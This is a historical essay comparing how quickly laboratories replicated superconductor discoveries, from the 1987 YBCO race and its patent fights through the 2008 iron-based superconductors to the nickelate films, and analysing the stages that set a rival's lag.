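Once the ingredients were public, groups then raced to identify which compound in the mixture was the superconductor. Chu's group had about a four-week head start. On 20 February, Robert Hazen at the Carnegie Institution in Washington received a sample from Houston. About a week later, he told Chu that the black compound contained yttrium, barium and copper in the ratio 1:2:3. He had a preliminary crystal structure by 5 March.

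Other laboratories reached the same answer within days of starting work, by different methods:

- Bell Labs worked out which compounds form when the three oxides are mixed in different proportions.
- Bellcore and the National Research Council of Canada took x-ray measurements of a single crystal, 40 micrometres long.
- IBM's Almaden laboratory in California combined electron microscopy, chemical analysis of tiny areas and x-ray diffraction.

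Their agreement made the formula, roughly YBa2Cu3O7, much more credible than one measurement could have. It also suggests that lacking any one instrument would not have delayed rivals for long, although Houston, which lacked one, had to ask for help.

Paul Grant, then at Almaden, remembered being awed by the resistance data but dismayed by the x-ray pattern, whose roughly 50 peaks indicated a badly mixed sample. He expected the result to be hard to reproduce, but he reproduced it within 48 hours.

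IBM later described the work as much harder when it opposed Houston's patent. In *T 0976/98 (Ya-Ba-Cu-O superconductor/HOUSTON)* (2002), the European Patent Office considered whether Houston's application of 6 February told a skilled reader enough to make the pure compound. IBM argued that its team had needed only four days but an enormous number of working hours, and that confidential know-how had been crucial. Houston replied that several laboratories had isolated the compound within a few days of seeing a preprint.

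IBM had a reason to make the step look difficult, which would weaken the patent, and Houston had a reason to make it look routine. The appeal board agreed with Houston on this point because numerous laboratories had isolated the compound within a couple of weeks of the paper's publication. But IBM's account of its working hours may also be true, since a large team can do several months of one person's work in four days. The short lags of 1987 therefore partly reflect how many people had set aside their other work.

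The original procedure could also be improved. The application of 6 February described baking the pellets for about 15 minutes and cooling them quickly in air. Cooling them slowly in oxygen works better, because the compound superconducts well with seven oxygen atoms per formula unit but stops superconducting below about six and a half. A rival patent application of 11 March already recommended slow cooling in oxygen.

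### Four laboratories and one patent

The American patent contest over YBCO produced better evidence of who was first than recollections, which are unreliable, especially when money and prizes are at stake. At the time, the United States awarded a patent to the first inventor, even if someone else had filed earlier, so the Patent Office spent about twelve years examining the laboratory records of Bell Labs, IBM Almaden, the Naval Research Laboratory and the University of Houston.

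According to Physics Today, nearly everyone agreed that the Houston and Alabama groups had made YBCO first. The Patent Office had to decide which of four laboratories had first made a sample that was at least 90% pure and superconducted above 70 K.

Bell Labs won the patent dispute in the autumn of 1999, after twelve years. Grant, who co-wrote IBM's application, said that the two leading contenders were "essentially declared a tie" and that Bell Labs won because it had filed first. Bertram Batlogg of Bell Labs disagreed and said his team had been ahead by more than a week, which "was long in those days". Grant also questioned whether Bell Labs had properly measured how much of its sample was superconducting. Even if Batlogg was right, his team's lead was probably less than a month.

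The European filings were just as close together. Two rivals filed applications on the pure compound on 10 and 11 March, eight and nine days after the journal published the recipe. Houston's application with the 1:2:3 formula followed on 26 March. The European Patent Office decided that Houston's earlier application, filed on 6 February, did not specify the compound's oxygen content precisely enough, so its claims to the pure compound could not date from then. By 26 March, the rivals had already filed, and Houston's own paper of 2 March also counted against it. Houston lost those claims and kept only its broader ones, to the original composition.

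The attorney may have advised secrecy to protect the black compound, but secrecy did not help enough. The group was the only one with a 90 K superconductor for about three weeks, but it did not know the compound's formula during that time. Once other groups had the recipe, they identified the compound and applied for patents in less than two weeks.

The contest is a good record of replication by closely matched laboratories but weak evidence about independent discovery, because all four contenders could read the recipe by 2 March. All four were American, so the patent records do not help to date the work in Beijing or Tokyo. The records also omit laboratories that tried to purify the compound and failed.

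### New York, 18 March

The American Physical Society held its March meeting in New York two weeks after the paper appeared. Of the 3,080 abstracts submitted in advance, only one was about superconductivity in the Zurich compound. The organisers had noticed the growing interest in December and added an evening session at short notice.

People began to queue at half past five, according to Time, and William Little of Stanford saw physicists "elbowing and fighting each other" to get in. The 1,140 seats filled within minutes, and several hundred people stood in the aisles. Müller, Tanaka, Chu, Zhao and Batlogg made up the first panel, and a long series of five-minute talks followed. The session ended at a quarter past three in the morning, but many people stayed until six, when the hotel took back the rooms.

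The discoverers had almost no lead in showing that yttrium could be replaced. Five teams reported this, from Ames and Brookhaven, Los Alamos, Bell Labs, Tokyo, and the Alabama-Houston-Carnegie collaboration. Together they replaced yttrium with eleven other elements, including ytterbium, and still found superconductivity above 90 K. According to records in Houston, the group there did a burst of work on these compounds between 12 and 16 March, and it submitted its paper on 16 March.

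The list of elements helps to explain why the recipe was so hard to keep secret. A rival who missed yttrium could have used one of several other elements and still found a 90 K superconductor. Lanthanum was also on the list, so even the three metals in the Zurich compound could superconduct above 90 K if combined in the new ratio. That compound may be what Zhao's team briefly saw near 70 K in December, though nobody identified it then.

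Researchers were already moving on to devices. The Almaden group had passed the crystal structure to IBM's laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, where colleagues made thin films of the compound overnight. Müller told the session that such films lost all resistance below 87 K. Later that spring, Frank Fradin, an editor at *Physical Review Letters*, told Time that the journal had received 98 papers on the subject and that results two to three weeks old were out of date.

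Some groups in New York hoped for superconductivity well above 90 K. Several had seen the resistance of mixed samples fall sharply near 240 K, by a factor of a hundred to a thousand, and said this looked like the early signs of the 90 K superconductor. Chu thought that, with the same luck, superconductivity at 240 K might come soon. Sixteen years later, Riordon gave the record at ordinary pressure as 134 K.

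## How one iron compound led to four families within six months of 2008

For about two decades after the New York meeting, physicists knew of no superconductors above 40 K except the cuprates. Magnesium diboride came close in 2001, at 39 K. Hideo Hosono's group at the Tokyo Institute of Technology found the next family while trying to make better materials for display screens.

In the late 1990s the group was developing transparent semiconductors from lanthanum, oxygen, copper and either sulfur or a closely related element. In 2005, hoping for magnetic behaviour, it replaced the copper with iron. An iron ion in such a crystal has one more unit of positive charge than a copper ion, so the group also replaced the sulfur with phosphorus, whose ion has one more unit of negative charge. According to Physics Today's *New family of quaternary iron-based compounds superconducts at tens of kelvin*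 (2008), the new compound superconducted at 4 K, and at 7 K with some fluorine in place of oxygen. Lead has a slightly higher critical temperature, and few physicists took up the work after the group published it in 2006.

Hosono's group then replaced the phosphorus with arsenic and about a tenth of the oxygen with fluorine, which raised the critical temperature to 26 K. The *Journal of the American Chemical Society* published the paper online on 23 February 2008. Again, few physicists noticed it at first.

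The crystal consists of iron arsenide layers, which carry the current, alternating with lanthanum oxide layers. Each fluorine atom that replaces an oxygen atom adds one electron, which moves into the iron arsenide. Changing the number of electrons in this way is called doping. Without doping, the compound does not superconduct, and its electrons settle into a magnetic pattern below about 140 K. Doping suppresses this pattern, and superconductivity appears.

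As with the first cuprate, chemists had made the parent compound years earlier. Wolfgang Jeitschko's group at the University of Münster was trying to make a compound of lanthanum, iron and arsenic in molten tin, but the tin had picked up oxygen from the air, so they got the layered oxide instead. The group later made about 50 compounds of this type. Jeitschko did not look for superconductivity in doped versions of them, although he had already discovered another class of superconductors.

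### From 26 to 55 kelvin in seven weeks

Genfu Chen was one of the few physicists who had noticed the 2006 paper. He joined Nanlin Wang's group at the Institute of Physics in Beijing in October 2007, and by December he was growing crystals of the undoped arsenide. When he and Wang heard about the 26 K result, they switched to doped samples and repeated it within a week. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Progresses in iron-based High-Tc superconductors shedding light on superconductivity mechanism* (2008) reports that Wang's group and Haihu Wen's group at the same institute both confirmed the discovery within a week of its publication.

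Wang's group posted its results in early March as a preprint, a paper made public before journal review. The preprint, *Superconducting properties of Fe-based layered superconductor LaO0.9F0.1-δFeAs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2008), describes a recipe that differs slightly from Hosono's and uses iron oxide as the source of oxygen because lanthanum oxide is so stable. The final baking took 50 hours, which limited how fast the group could work.

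Researchers next replaced the lanthanum. On 25 March Xianhui Chen's group at the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei reported superconductivity at 43 K in a samarium version. Wang's group reported 41 K with cerium a day later. On 28 March Zhao Zhongxian, who had led the Beijing work on YBCO in 1987, reported 52 K with praseodymium, and his group soon reached 51.9 K with neodymium. On 13 April his group submitted a preprint reporting 55 K in a samarium compound made under high pressure, though Physics Today's *Iron-based superconductors* (2009) dates this result to March.

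The Hefei group and Wang's group got their results independently. According to a note at the end of the cerium paper, Chen, Li and colleagues (2008), *Superconductivity at 41 K and its competition with spin-density-wave instability*, Wang's group learned about the samarium compound only after finishing its own work. But both groups had Hosono's recipe, just as the laboratories that tried strontium in December 1986 all had the one from Zurich.

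Hosono's group had concluded that adding electrons was critical and that removing them would not work. About a month later, Wen's group reported in *Superconductivity at 25 K in hole doped (La1-xSrx)OFeAs* (2008) that the compound also superconducted when they removed electrons by replacing some of the lanthanum with strontium. (A "hole" is a missing electron.)

Hosono's group also raised its own compound's transition temperature to 43 K by putting it under pressure. But groups that had started from Hosono's paper had already taken the record at ordinary pressure.

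### Why replacing lanthanum was obvious

Lanthanum is the first of the rare earths, a row of elements with very similar chemistry. Their atoms get slightly smaller along the row, from lanthanum through cerium, praseodymium, neodymium and samarium to gadolinium and beyond. Replacing one with the next therefore shrinks a crystal without changing its structure much.

Chemists already knew that the other versions existed. *Superconductivity at 43 K in Samarium-arsenide Oxides SmFeAsO1-xFx* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2008) cites two earlier catalogues of the arsenides and phosphides that include all of these elements. A chemist with the catalogues and Hosono's paper had a list of compounds to dope and test.

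Researchers also had a reason to expect the smaller atoms to help. *Pressure Effect on the superconducting properties of LaO1-xFxFeAs(x=0.11) superconductor* (2008) found that squeezing the lanthanum compound raised its critical temperature by about 1.2 K for every 10,000 atmospheres. Smaller atoms squeeze the crystal from within, the idea that had led Chu's group to yttrium. By late March the idea was so familiar that a reader of the blog post *superconductivity fun continues* (2008), having seen the lanthanum, samarium and cerium results, jokingly made the "bold prediction" that more of the series would follow.

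The table shows how much the crystal shrank. The volumes are in cubic ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and are for the crystal's repeating unit, calculated from the dimensions each group reported. All temperatures are onsets.

| Rare earth | Group | Preprint in 2008 | Onset | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanthanum | Wang, Beijing | early March | 26 K | 141.2 |
| Cerium | Wang, Beijing | 26 March | 41 K | 137.3 |
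| Praseodymium | Zhao, Beijing | 28 March | 52 K | 134.7 |
| Samarium | Chen, Hefei | 25 March | 43 K | 132.4 |
| Samarium | Zhao, Beijing | 13 April | 55 K | 129.2 |

Zhao's samarium crystal is about 8% smaller than the lanthanum one, and its critical temperature is more than twice as high. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because the critical temperatures of the two samarium samples differ by 12 K. Hefei's samarium sample also has a smaller crystal than the praseodymium sample but a lower critical temperature.

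The two laboratories prepared their samples differently. The Hefei group baked its pellets for 40 hours in a sealed quartz tube, which can let some fluorine escape. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2008), in *Superconductivity at 52 K in iron-based F-doped layered quaternary compound Pr[O1-xFx]FeAs*, used a press that applied about 60,000 atmospheres for two hours and kept much more of the fluorine in. Zhao's group probably gained some of the extra 12 K from better doping.

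Later in April, Zhao's group made fluorine-free versions with five rare earths, doping them by leaving out some of the oxygen. Ren, Che and colleagues (2008), in *Superconductivity and Phase Diagram in Iron-based Arsenic-oxides ReFeAsO1-δ*, report that the critical temperature rose as the rare-earth atom became smaller, again reaching 55 K with samarium. Since one group made the whole series by the same method, this is better evidence that the atom's size affects the critical temperature.

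The trend did not continue with gadolinium, the next element that the catalogues list after samarium. Wen's group reached only about 36 K with it (Cheng, Fang and colleagues, 2008, *Superconductivity at 36 K in Gadolinium-arsenide Oxides GdO1-xFxFeAs*). Another group soon reached 53.5 K with gadolinium by leaving out oxygen, which was still below the highest temperature for samarium. The 36 K figure therefore mostly reflected how the material was prepared.

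### The barium family

The first new structure came from Dirk Johrendt's group at the Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. If the iron arsenide layers alone mattered, other crystals containing them might superconduct too. Johrendt remembered a 1980 paper on barium iron arsenide, BaFe2As2, which has the same layers with barium between them instead of lanthanum oxide. His group found that it goes through a magnetic change at 140 K, similar to the one in Hosono's parent compound.

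Rotter, Tegel and Johrendt (2008) report in *Superconductivity at 38 K in the iron arsenide (Ba1-xKx)Fe2As2* that they first tried to add electrons by replacing some of the barium with lanthanum, but could not get enough lanthanum into the crystal. They then removed electrons by replacing about 40% of the barium with potassium, and the compound superconducted at 38 K. Physics Today later called the potassium version their first attempt, which omits the lanthanum failure and makes the search sound easier than it was.

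The Munich preprint appeared in late May. In early June, Chu's group in Houston reported 37 K in compounds with strontium and either potassium or caesium in place of barium. Sasmal, Lv and colleagues (2008), in *Superconducting Fe-based compounds (A1-xSrx)Fe2As2 with A = K and Cs*, say they learned of the Munich result when their own work was nearly complete. If so, the Houston group would have found the family within a few weeks of the Munich group without its help.

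Wang's group in Beijing reported the potassium and strontium compound at almost the same time. The group's paper, *Superconductivity in hole-doped (Sr1-xKx)Fe2As2* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2008), cites the Munich result as a precedent and does not claim that the work started earlier, so it looks more like an extension of that result by chemical substitution.

Rotter, Pangerl and colleagues (2008) note in *Superconductivity and Crystal Structures of (Ba1-xKx)Fe2As2* that by July much of the research had moved from the old family to the new, oxygen-free compounds, because pure samples and large crystals of these were much easier to make.

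### Lithium, three times

The lithium compound, LiFeAs, is the clearest case of several groups arriving at the same material. Robert Juza had made it forty years earlier, and nobody had noticed that it superconducts. In 2008 three groups found this out within about two weeks, each by a different route:

- Changqing Jin, at the Institute of Physics in Beijing, wanted a material that his colleagues were not already working on. He looked for the simplest way to balance the charge of the iron arsenide layers and chose lithium.
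- Simon Clarke's group at Oxford searched a database of crystal structures for compounds that contain iron arsenide layers.
- Chu's group in Houston had been replacing more and more of the strontium in its own compounds with other metals, and tried lithium as part of this work.

Jin's group was first, posting a preprint at the end of June that reported superconductivity at up to 18 K. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2008) note in *The superconductivity at 18 K in LiFeAs system* that the other two groups followed two weeks later.

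Oxford has the best claim to an independent discovery. In *Structure and superconductivity of LiFeAs*, Pitcher, Parker and colleagues (2008) write that they learned of Jin's work while preparing their manuscript. By then they had presumably measured two samples and used a neutron source to locate the lithium atoms, which x-rays barely detect. The Houston group cites both other papers without saying when it learned of them. All three groups knew from Hosono's work, and probably from Munich's, that iron arsenide layers were worth looking for, so they were independent only in the last step.

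Three groups agreed within two weeks that the compound superconducts, but the second and third corrected the first group's account of it. Jin's group had reported that the compound needs a large shortage of lithium to superconduct. Tapp, Tang and colleagues (2008), in *LiFeAs*, found superconductivity at 18 K in a sample with equal amounts of the three elements, and disagreed with Jin's group about the crystal structure too. Oxford's two samples had almost the same structure but superconducted at 16 K and 10 K. *To What Extent Iron-Pnictide New Superconductors Have Been Clarified* (2009) still described the compound as very sensitive to preparation.

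Some later results were less separate than they looked. Scientific American's *An Iron Key to High-Temperature Superconductivity?* reports that two groups, led by Wang in Beijing and Paul Canfield at Iowa State University, independently found in late July that the barium compound responds similarly to strong magnetic fields from different directions. Both groups had collaborators at Los Alamos.

### Selenium, because of a safety rule

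The fourth family came from Maw-Kuen Wu, whose group in Alabama had made the first YBCO. He was now at the Academia Sinica in Taipei, which did not allow him to work with arsenic, so he and his colleagues used selenium, which is less toxic. Selenium also balances the iron's charge by itself, without other atoms between the crystal's layers.

In July 2008, *Superconductivity in the PbO-type Structure α-FeSe* (Hsu, Luo et al., 2008) reported that iron selenide loses all resistance at 8 K. Iron selenide contains neither arsenic nor phosphorus, so it is not strictly an iron pnictide, but its layers have the same structure. Chemists had already studied the compound extensively, but the superconductor appears cleanly only in samples made with slightly too little selenium. No second group appears to have reported it at the same time. Wu had turned to iron selenide because of the safety rule, and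 laboratories free to use arsenic had less reason to try it.

Researchers had found four families in about five months. Three of these researchers, Chu, Wu and Zhao, had also been central to the race for YBCO 21 years earlier.

### What preprints changed

In 1987 news of a result travelled by telephone, fax, newspaper and conference talk. By 2008 physicists routinely posted preprints on arXiv, a public server where anyone could read them within a day or so. Physics Today counted about 2.5 preprints a day on the new superconductors over the following year and a half, or roughly 1,300 in total. Physics World's *Surprise return* (2008) reports just over 100 papers by September 2008, though the same rate would have produced more than 400 by then. It may have counted only journal papers.

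The number of papers measures attention more than progress, since many of them were theoretical. The papers' references are better evidence that preprints saved time. Zhao's praseodymium paper of 28 March cites the Hefei preprint from three days earlier and the cerium preprint from two days earlier. By contrast, the Zurich paper had received almost no citations by the end of 1986.

Journals were much slower. *Nature* published the Hefei result in June, according to the entry for *Superconductivity at 43K in SmFeAsO1-xFx* (2008). A laboratory that read only journals would have learned about the 43 K result more than two months late, when the record was already 55 K and a group in Munich had found a second family.

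Preprints also weakened one reason for secrecy, the fear of losing credit to a rival. A dated preprint establishes who was first, so a group can publish its recipe at once. The Hefei preprint gave the ingredients, temperatures and baking times. Even with preprints, the Houston group would still have had its main reason for secrecy in 1987, which was to protect its patents.

But the first and fastest replication depended little on preprints. Hosono's paper appeared on a journal's website, and some physicists heard about it from chemists. Wang's group could repeat the result within a week mainly because Chen already had the undoped material.

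### Why Chinese groups were so well placed

By late April, at least four Chinese groups, three of them at the Institute of Physics, had reported new iron compounds, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Second family of high-temperature superconductors discovered* (2008). The institute's annual budget was $25 million, low by Western standards. Its director, Wang Yupeng, credited its success to decades of work on cuprates, steady government support and a strong staff. He gave this explanation after the success, and it reflected well on his institute. Laboratories in Japan and the United States also had decades of experience with cuprates.

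Some groups had more specific advantages. Chen's crystals gave Wang's group a head start of about two months. Zhao's group had the high-pressure press, though this mattered mostly for the step from 43 K to 55 K, since the Hefei group had passed 40 K with an ordinary furnace. Having several groups in one building also helped. In its 52 K paper, Zhao's group thanked Wen for help with the resistance measurements, although the two groups were competing. The competition also pushed Jin towards lithium, because his colleagues were already working on everything else.

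The Chinese lead was clearest in the rare-earth series, where the next step was obvious to everyone and the fastest group won. In the search for new structures, groups in Munich, Beijing and Taipei each found one family first. Happening to remember an old paper, or having a rule against arsenic, could matter as much as speed in that search.

### The two episodes compared

The table shows the time to each result from the publication of the discovery (mid-September 1986 for the cuprates, 23 February 2008 for the iron pnictides) and from the first public confirmation by another group (28 November 1986 and early March 2008, respectively). Each result's date is the day it became public.

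| Result | Cuprates, since publication | Iron, since publication | Cuprates, since confirmation | Iron, since confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another group confirms the discovery | 2½ months | 1 to 2 weeks | – | – |
| A substitution raises the critical temperature | 3½ months | 1 month | 1 month | 3 weeks |
| The critical temperature at least doubles | 5 months | 5 weeks | 11 weeks | under 4 weeks |
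| A different structure superconducts | 5 months | 3 months | 11 weeks | about 12 weeks |

Counted from publication, the iron superconductors spread much faster than the cuprates at every step, mostly because another group confirmed the discovery sooner (first row). After confirmation, the first improvement took three weeks instead of a month, and the first new structure took about as long as it had in 1987. In 1986, two months had passed before the first successful groups began the experiment. By 2008, the cuprates had probably made physicists more willing to believe in an unlikely superconductor, and one group was already preparing samples.

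The third row is an exception because replacing one rare earth with another was enough to double the critical temperature in the iron compounds, whereas the cuprates needed a new structure. That is why the third and fourth rows have the same cuprate dates. The comparison is also slightly too favorable to 1987, because Houston's announcement left out the recipe, while each iron preprint included one.

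The intervals in the table cannot start from the discovery, because Physics Today gives only a year, 2007, for Hosono's arsenide. If the 26 K sample is that old, his group was the only one with it for at least two months, compared with about ten months for the Zurich group and its cuprate.

### Where the critical temperature levelled off

The rapid gains ended with the 55 K result on 13 April, seven weeks after Hosono's paper. By June, Chu's group suspected a limit of around 55 K for that structure, because pressure raised the samarium compound's critical temperature when the doping was low but reduced it when the doping was high. The group had therefore turned to compounds without oxygen. Physics Today later described a possible reason for the limit. The critical temperature seems to depend on the angle between the iron and arsenic atoms, and samarium brings that angle close to the value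 that gives the highest critical temperature.

Later work raised the highest transition temperatures only slightly. In November 2008, Wu and Xie's *Superconductivity at 56 K in Samarium-doped SrFeAsF* reported a transition one kelvin higher in a related fluoride. *Phase diagram and superconductivity at 58.1 K in α-FeAs free SmFeAsO1-xFx* (2013) reported a record for the samarium compound only about 3 K higher than five years earlier.

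Iron selenide started with the lowest transition temperature but improved the most. It reached 27 K under pressure within months, and *Fe-vacancy order and superconductivity in PbO-type tetragonal β-Fe1-xSe* (2013) cites signs of superconductivity at 65 K in films a single layer thick. This is still below the 77 K threshold that the cuprates passed in 1987.

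## What makes a discovery quick or slow to copy

The Tokyo group's experiment of November 1986 took seven days, yet it ended 290 days after the Zurich discovery. Most of that lag had nothing to do with how hard the experiment was. Once a result is public, a group that wants to repeat it has to get through five stages:

1. Noticing: it learns of the result.
2. Believing: it decides that the result is probably real and worth its time.
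3. Obtaining: it gets the materials and equipment.
4. Carrying out: it does the work, including the failed attempts.
5. Verifying: it establishes that it has the same thing as the discoverer.

A group's lag is the sum of the five. But the discoverer's lead ends when the first group succeeds, so it also depends on how many groups try. If each group has a one in ten chance of succeeding in any given month, a single group will need ten months on average. If thirty groups work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds in the first month is about 96%. A discoverer can therefore lose the lead quickly even if the typical rival would struggle to copy the result.

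### Noticing

The first cuprate took months to attract attention, but by the spring of 1987 news spread faster than journals could print it. Greene's *Is Quality a Casualty in the Race to Publish?* gives the example of an IBM film that could carry a hundred times more current than before. Most scientists learned of it from newspapers, six weeks before *Physical Review Letters* published the details.

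Newspapers were also the first to report the next family of cuprates. Hiroshi Maeda's group in Tsukuba, Japan, had found superconductivity at up to 105 K in an oxide of bismuth, calcium, strontium and copper, and a Japanese business newspaper reported this on 22 January 1988. According to Physics Today, most American researchers first heard of it four days later, from a brief item in the *New York Times*. Unlike in 1987, preprints reached most laboratories soon afterwards, so researchers there did not have to guess the ingredients for long.

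Researchers can also overlook a material they already have. Chemists had studied magnesium diboride in the 1950s, according to Scientific American. Nobody knew that it was a superconductor until Jun Akimitsu of Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo announced a critical temperature of 39 K on 10 January 2001.

Physics Today's *New Conventional Superconductor Found with a Surprisingly High Tc* gives two possible reasons why superconductivity in magnesium diboride was not found earlier. Theodore Geballe suspected that the methods of the 1950s, which had produced other superconducting borides, would have yielded an insulating oxide when used with magnesium. Zachary Fisk pointed out that one of the leading searchers made his compounds in an arc furnace, where magnesium evaporates long before boron melts. Akimitsu's group came across the compound while testing mixtures of magnesium, boron and a metal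 such as titanium, when it found that the best superconductor contained no titanium.

Paul Canfield's group at Iowa State University posted the first outside preprint, with instructions for making pure samples, on 31 January. This was three weeks after Akimitsu named the compound and a month before Akimitsu's own paper appeared in *Nature*. By April there were more than 40 preprints. Laboratories could buy the powder for less than two dollars a gram. They could also make it by heating boron in magnesium vapour for as little as a couple of hours, as Canfield and George Crabtree wrote in *Physics Today* in 2003.

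A long search does not guarantee the discoverer a long lead over rival groups. Researchers had missed this superconductor for about half a century, but rivals needed to know little more than the compound's name to make it.

### Believing

Researchers believed claims of new superconductors more readily after the cuprates. Douglas Finnemore's group at Iowa State had dismissed the Zurich paper in 1986, but within three months of Akimitsu's announcement he was measuring how well magnesium diboride carries current.

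A group can believe a result and still think it isn't worth pursuing. On 26 May 1987 *Zeitschrift für Physik* received a paper from the University of Caen on a new family of superconductors made of bismuth, strontium, copper and oxygen. Two of its authors, Claude Michel and Bernard Raveau, had made the compound that Bednorz was trying to copy when he found the first cuprate superconductor. The oxides superconducted at only 7 to 22 K, and Raveau described them at several meetings that summer.

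Two strong laboratories repeated the result and then stopped working on it. At Du Pont, Arthur Sleight and his colleagues confirmed it soon after hearing Raveau speak, but stopped after they tried barium in place of strontium and found no superconductivity. Bertram Batlogg's group at Bell Labs stopped because its samples expelled very little magnetic field.

Both laboratories had missed a much better superconductor. Maeda's oxide of January 1988 contained the same elements as the Caen oxide, plus calcium, and superconducted at up to 105 K. It came eight months after the journal received the Caen paper, although each experiment took only days.

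Their decisions were reasonable at the time, because YBCO was already known to superconduct at 90 K and physicists were busy checking reports of superconductivity above 200 K. But the Tokyo group could have stopped for the same reason as Batlogg in November 1986, when its first sample also gave a weak magnetic signal. Chu's group did persist with bismuth. It had begun replacing yttrium with bismuth in May 1987, independently of the French work according to Chu, and by November he was convinced that such oxides could reach 80 K.

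Nowotny and Felt (1997) examine this kind of attention in *Reconfiguring actors and knowledge*, a chapter of their history of the field, which draws on interviews and visits to institutions. They argue that belief helped to create the field. Promises of new technologies mobilised scientists and policy-makers, although little solid evidence yet supported those promises. This briefly shifted parts of the science system that normally change slowly. Each group's preparation still mattered, and the institutions later returned to their usual pattern.

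This account explains why so many groups joined in 1987 better than it explains the first replications, because the Tokyo and Houston groups began work before there was any excitement to join. But enthusiasm can shorten a lead by increasing the number of groups that try, without making any of them more skilful. It can also draw people away from less glamorous results, as may have happened with the bismuth oxide from Caen.

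### Powders and kilns

Groups copying the cuprates could easily get what they needed. Even high school students in Gilroy, California, made YBCO, with help from Paul Grant of IBM's Almaden laboratory. Johnston notes in *A little bit of high-Tc history* that Grant described the experiment, in which his daughter took part, in *New Scientist* in 1987.

Education Week's *Coming In Out Of The Cold* (1989) describes the students' three attempts. They ground together yttrium oxide, barium carbonate and copper oxide, all cheap, and baked the mixture for 12 hours at 925 °C in the school's jewellery kiln, adjusting the thermostat by hand. The first batch melted. They reground the second, pressed it into a pellet and baked it for another 12 hours. When they cooled it in liquid nitrogen, which a local dermatologist used for freezing warts, it did not levitate a magnet. Their barium carbonate turned out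 to be only 80% pure. They borrowed a purer batch from a junior college, and the third attempt worked.

The students had help that a rival laboratory would have lacked. Grant, who had already made the compound, explained the procedure and suggested the final baking, and IBM lent them the press. Grant later said that teachers around the world had repeated the experiment, and the class's teacher, David Pribyl, offered written instructions by post. This suggests instructions were often enough, although teachers whose pellets failed may not have told Grant.

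Professional laboratories had better furnaces and people who already knew oxides. Friedman reports in *DuPont Superconductivity Team Achieves, Thanks To 'Networking'* that Du Pont had begun a large research effort on superconductors, centred on metal oxides, in the mid-1960s. Sleight had discovered superconductivity in barium lead bismuth oxide in 1975.

Other superconductors are harder to work with. Thallium, an ingredient of the 1988 record holder, is extremely toxic, and that spring Bell Labs had still not decided whether to work on it extensively. Later records needed extreme pressure. *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* lists superconductivity at 203 K in a hydrogen-sulfur compound in 2015, at about 1.5 million atmospheres, and at 260 K in a lanthanum-hydrogen compound in 2019, at about 1.9 million atmospheres. Far fewer laboratories can reach such pressures than can bake a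 powder, just as few AI developers can afford the computing power for the largest models.

### Carrying out the work

The fastest replication took one night. On Monday 22 February 1988, at a congress in Houston, Zhengzhi Sheng and Allen Hermann of the University of Arkansas presented a poster on an oxide of thallium, calcium, barium and copper. Its resistance vanished at 106 K. The next day, Uma Chowdhry of Du Pont announced at the congress that her colleagues had confirmed overnight the superconductivity above 100 K. Within two weeks, Grant announced that IBM's Almaden group had reached 125 K.

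Sheng and Hermann had found an earlier version without calcium, which worked above 80 K, in October 1987. They did not announce it until 22 January because a university office was slow to process their patent application. In those three months or so, apparently no rival discovered that thallium worked. After they published the better compound, they held the record for less than two weeks.

The bismuth oxide was much harder to copy. Nearly every laboratory that made it saw some expulsion of a magnetic field at 110 to 120 K, but in most samples the resistance vanished only near 85 K. Several groups soon identified the 85 K compound. But when Physics Today described the work in April, after more than two months of intense effort, nobody had isolated the compound responsible for the effect at 110 to 120 K.

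Researchers at Bellcore found that heating a sample near 880 °C for several days increased the amount of the 110 K material. They thought this material grew as thin shells around grains of the 85 K compound, and that current still had to cross ordinary material between the shells because they did not touch. Three tiny crystals supported this explanation, as all of them lost their resistance above 100 K, one at 107 K.

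Many of the same laboratories worked on both thallium and bismuth, so skill does not explain why thallium was easy and bismuth hard. The two materials have closely related structures, but Robert Hazen, who had analysed the YBCO sample from Houston a year earlier, found fewer defects in the thallium crystals. He answered "We are at the mercy of nature" when Physics Today asked him whether experience with thallium would help to isolate the bismuth compound.

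Making these oxides required more than the correct chemical formula. The best thallium superconductor contains thallium, calcium, barium and copper in the ratio 2:2:2:3, but mixing the ingredients in that ratio did not produce it. The Almaden group got the best results by starting from 1:3:1:3.

### Five groups in two and a half years

The nickelates, a family of nickel oxides, were harder still. Nickel is next to copper in the periodic table, and theorists had proposed in 1999 that one of its oxides might behave like a cuprate. In August 2019 Harold Hwang's group at Stanford University reported superconductivity at 9 to 15 K in a neodymium nickel oxide containing strontium. The samples were films about ten nanometres thick.

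The Stanford paper was widely noticed, so lack of awareness doesn't explain why few groups repeated its result. Zhou, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Progress on the Emergent Infinite-Layer Ni-Based Superconductors*, count more than 250 citations of the paper by February 2022, but they knew of only five groups, including Stanford and their own, that had made a superconducting film.

The procedure has two steps. A laboratory first uses laser pulses to deposit a film with three oxygen atoms for each nickel atom. It then removes one in three of the oxygen atoms by heating the film at 260 to 280 °C for four to six hours in a sealed glass tube with calcium hydride powder. Too little heating leaves the oxygen in, and too much makes the metal atoms start to move and the crystal break down.

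The first step is delicate too. *Aspects of the Synthesis of Thin Film Superconducting Infinite-Layer Nickelates* (2020) explains that the starting film has to stretch by 2.6% to fit the crystal beneath it, and that its quality varies with subtle changes in how it grows. Zhou and colleagues add that the result may depend on the size of the tube and where the film lies relative to the powder, and they call success "highly random". Their group had also tried to avoid the chemical step by growing films at seven oxygen pressures on nine base crystals, but none of the 63 kinds of film superconducted.

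In April 2020, eight months after the Stanford report, a group at the National University of Singapore posted *Phase diagram and superconducting dome of infinite-layer Nd1-xSrxNiO2 thin films*, based on films it had made itself. Hai-Hu Wen's group, now at Nanjing University, also succeeded that year. In 2008 the same group, then in Beijing, had confirmed Hosono's discovery within two weeks of its publication, so the longer lag for nickelates was probably due more to the material than to the researchers.

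The difficulty lasted for years. Gutiérrez–Llorente, Raji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards reliable synthesis of superconducting infinite layer nickelate thin films*, still write that only a few groups worldwide had the necessary expertise. They heated one film in four rounds, for a little over four hours in total, and opened the tube after each round to measure the film. Superconductivity appeared after the first round, but the resistance reached zero only after further heating.

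Earlier work on the neodymium films found that the finished film never superconducts if a certain x-ray reflection from the starting film appears below about 48 degrees. A group that knows this can discard a bad film before spending hours on the second step.

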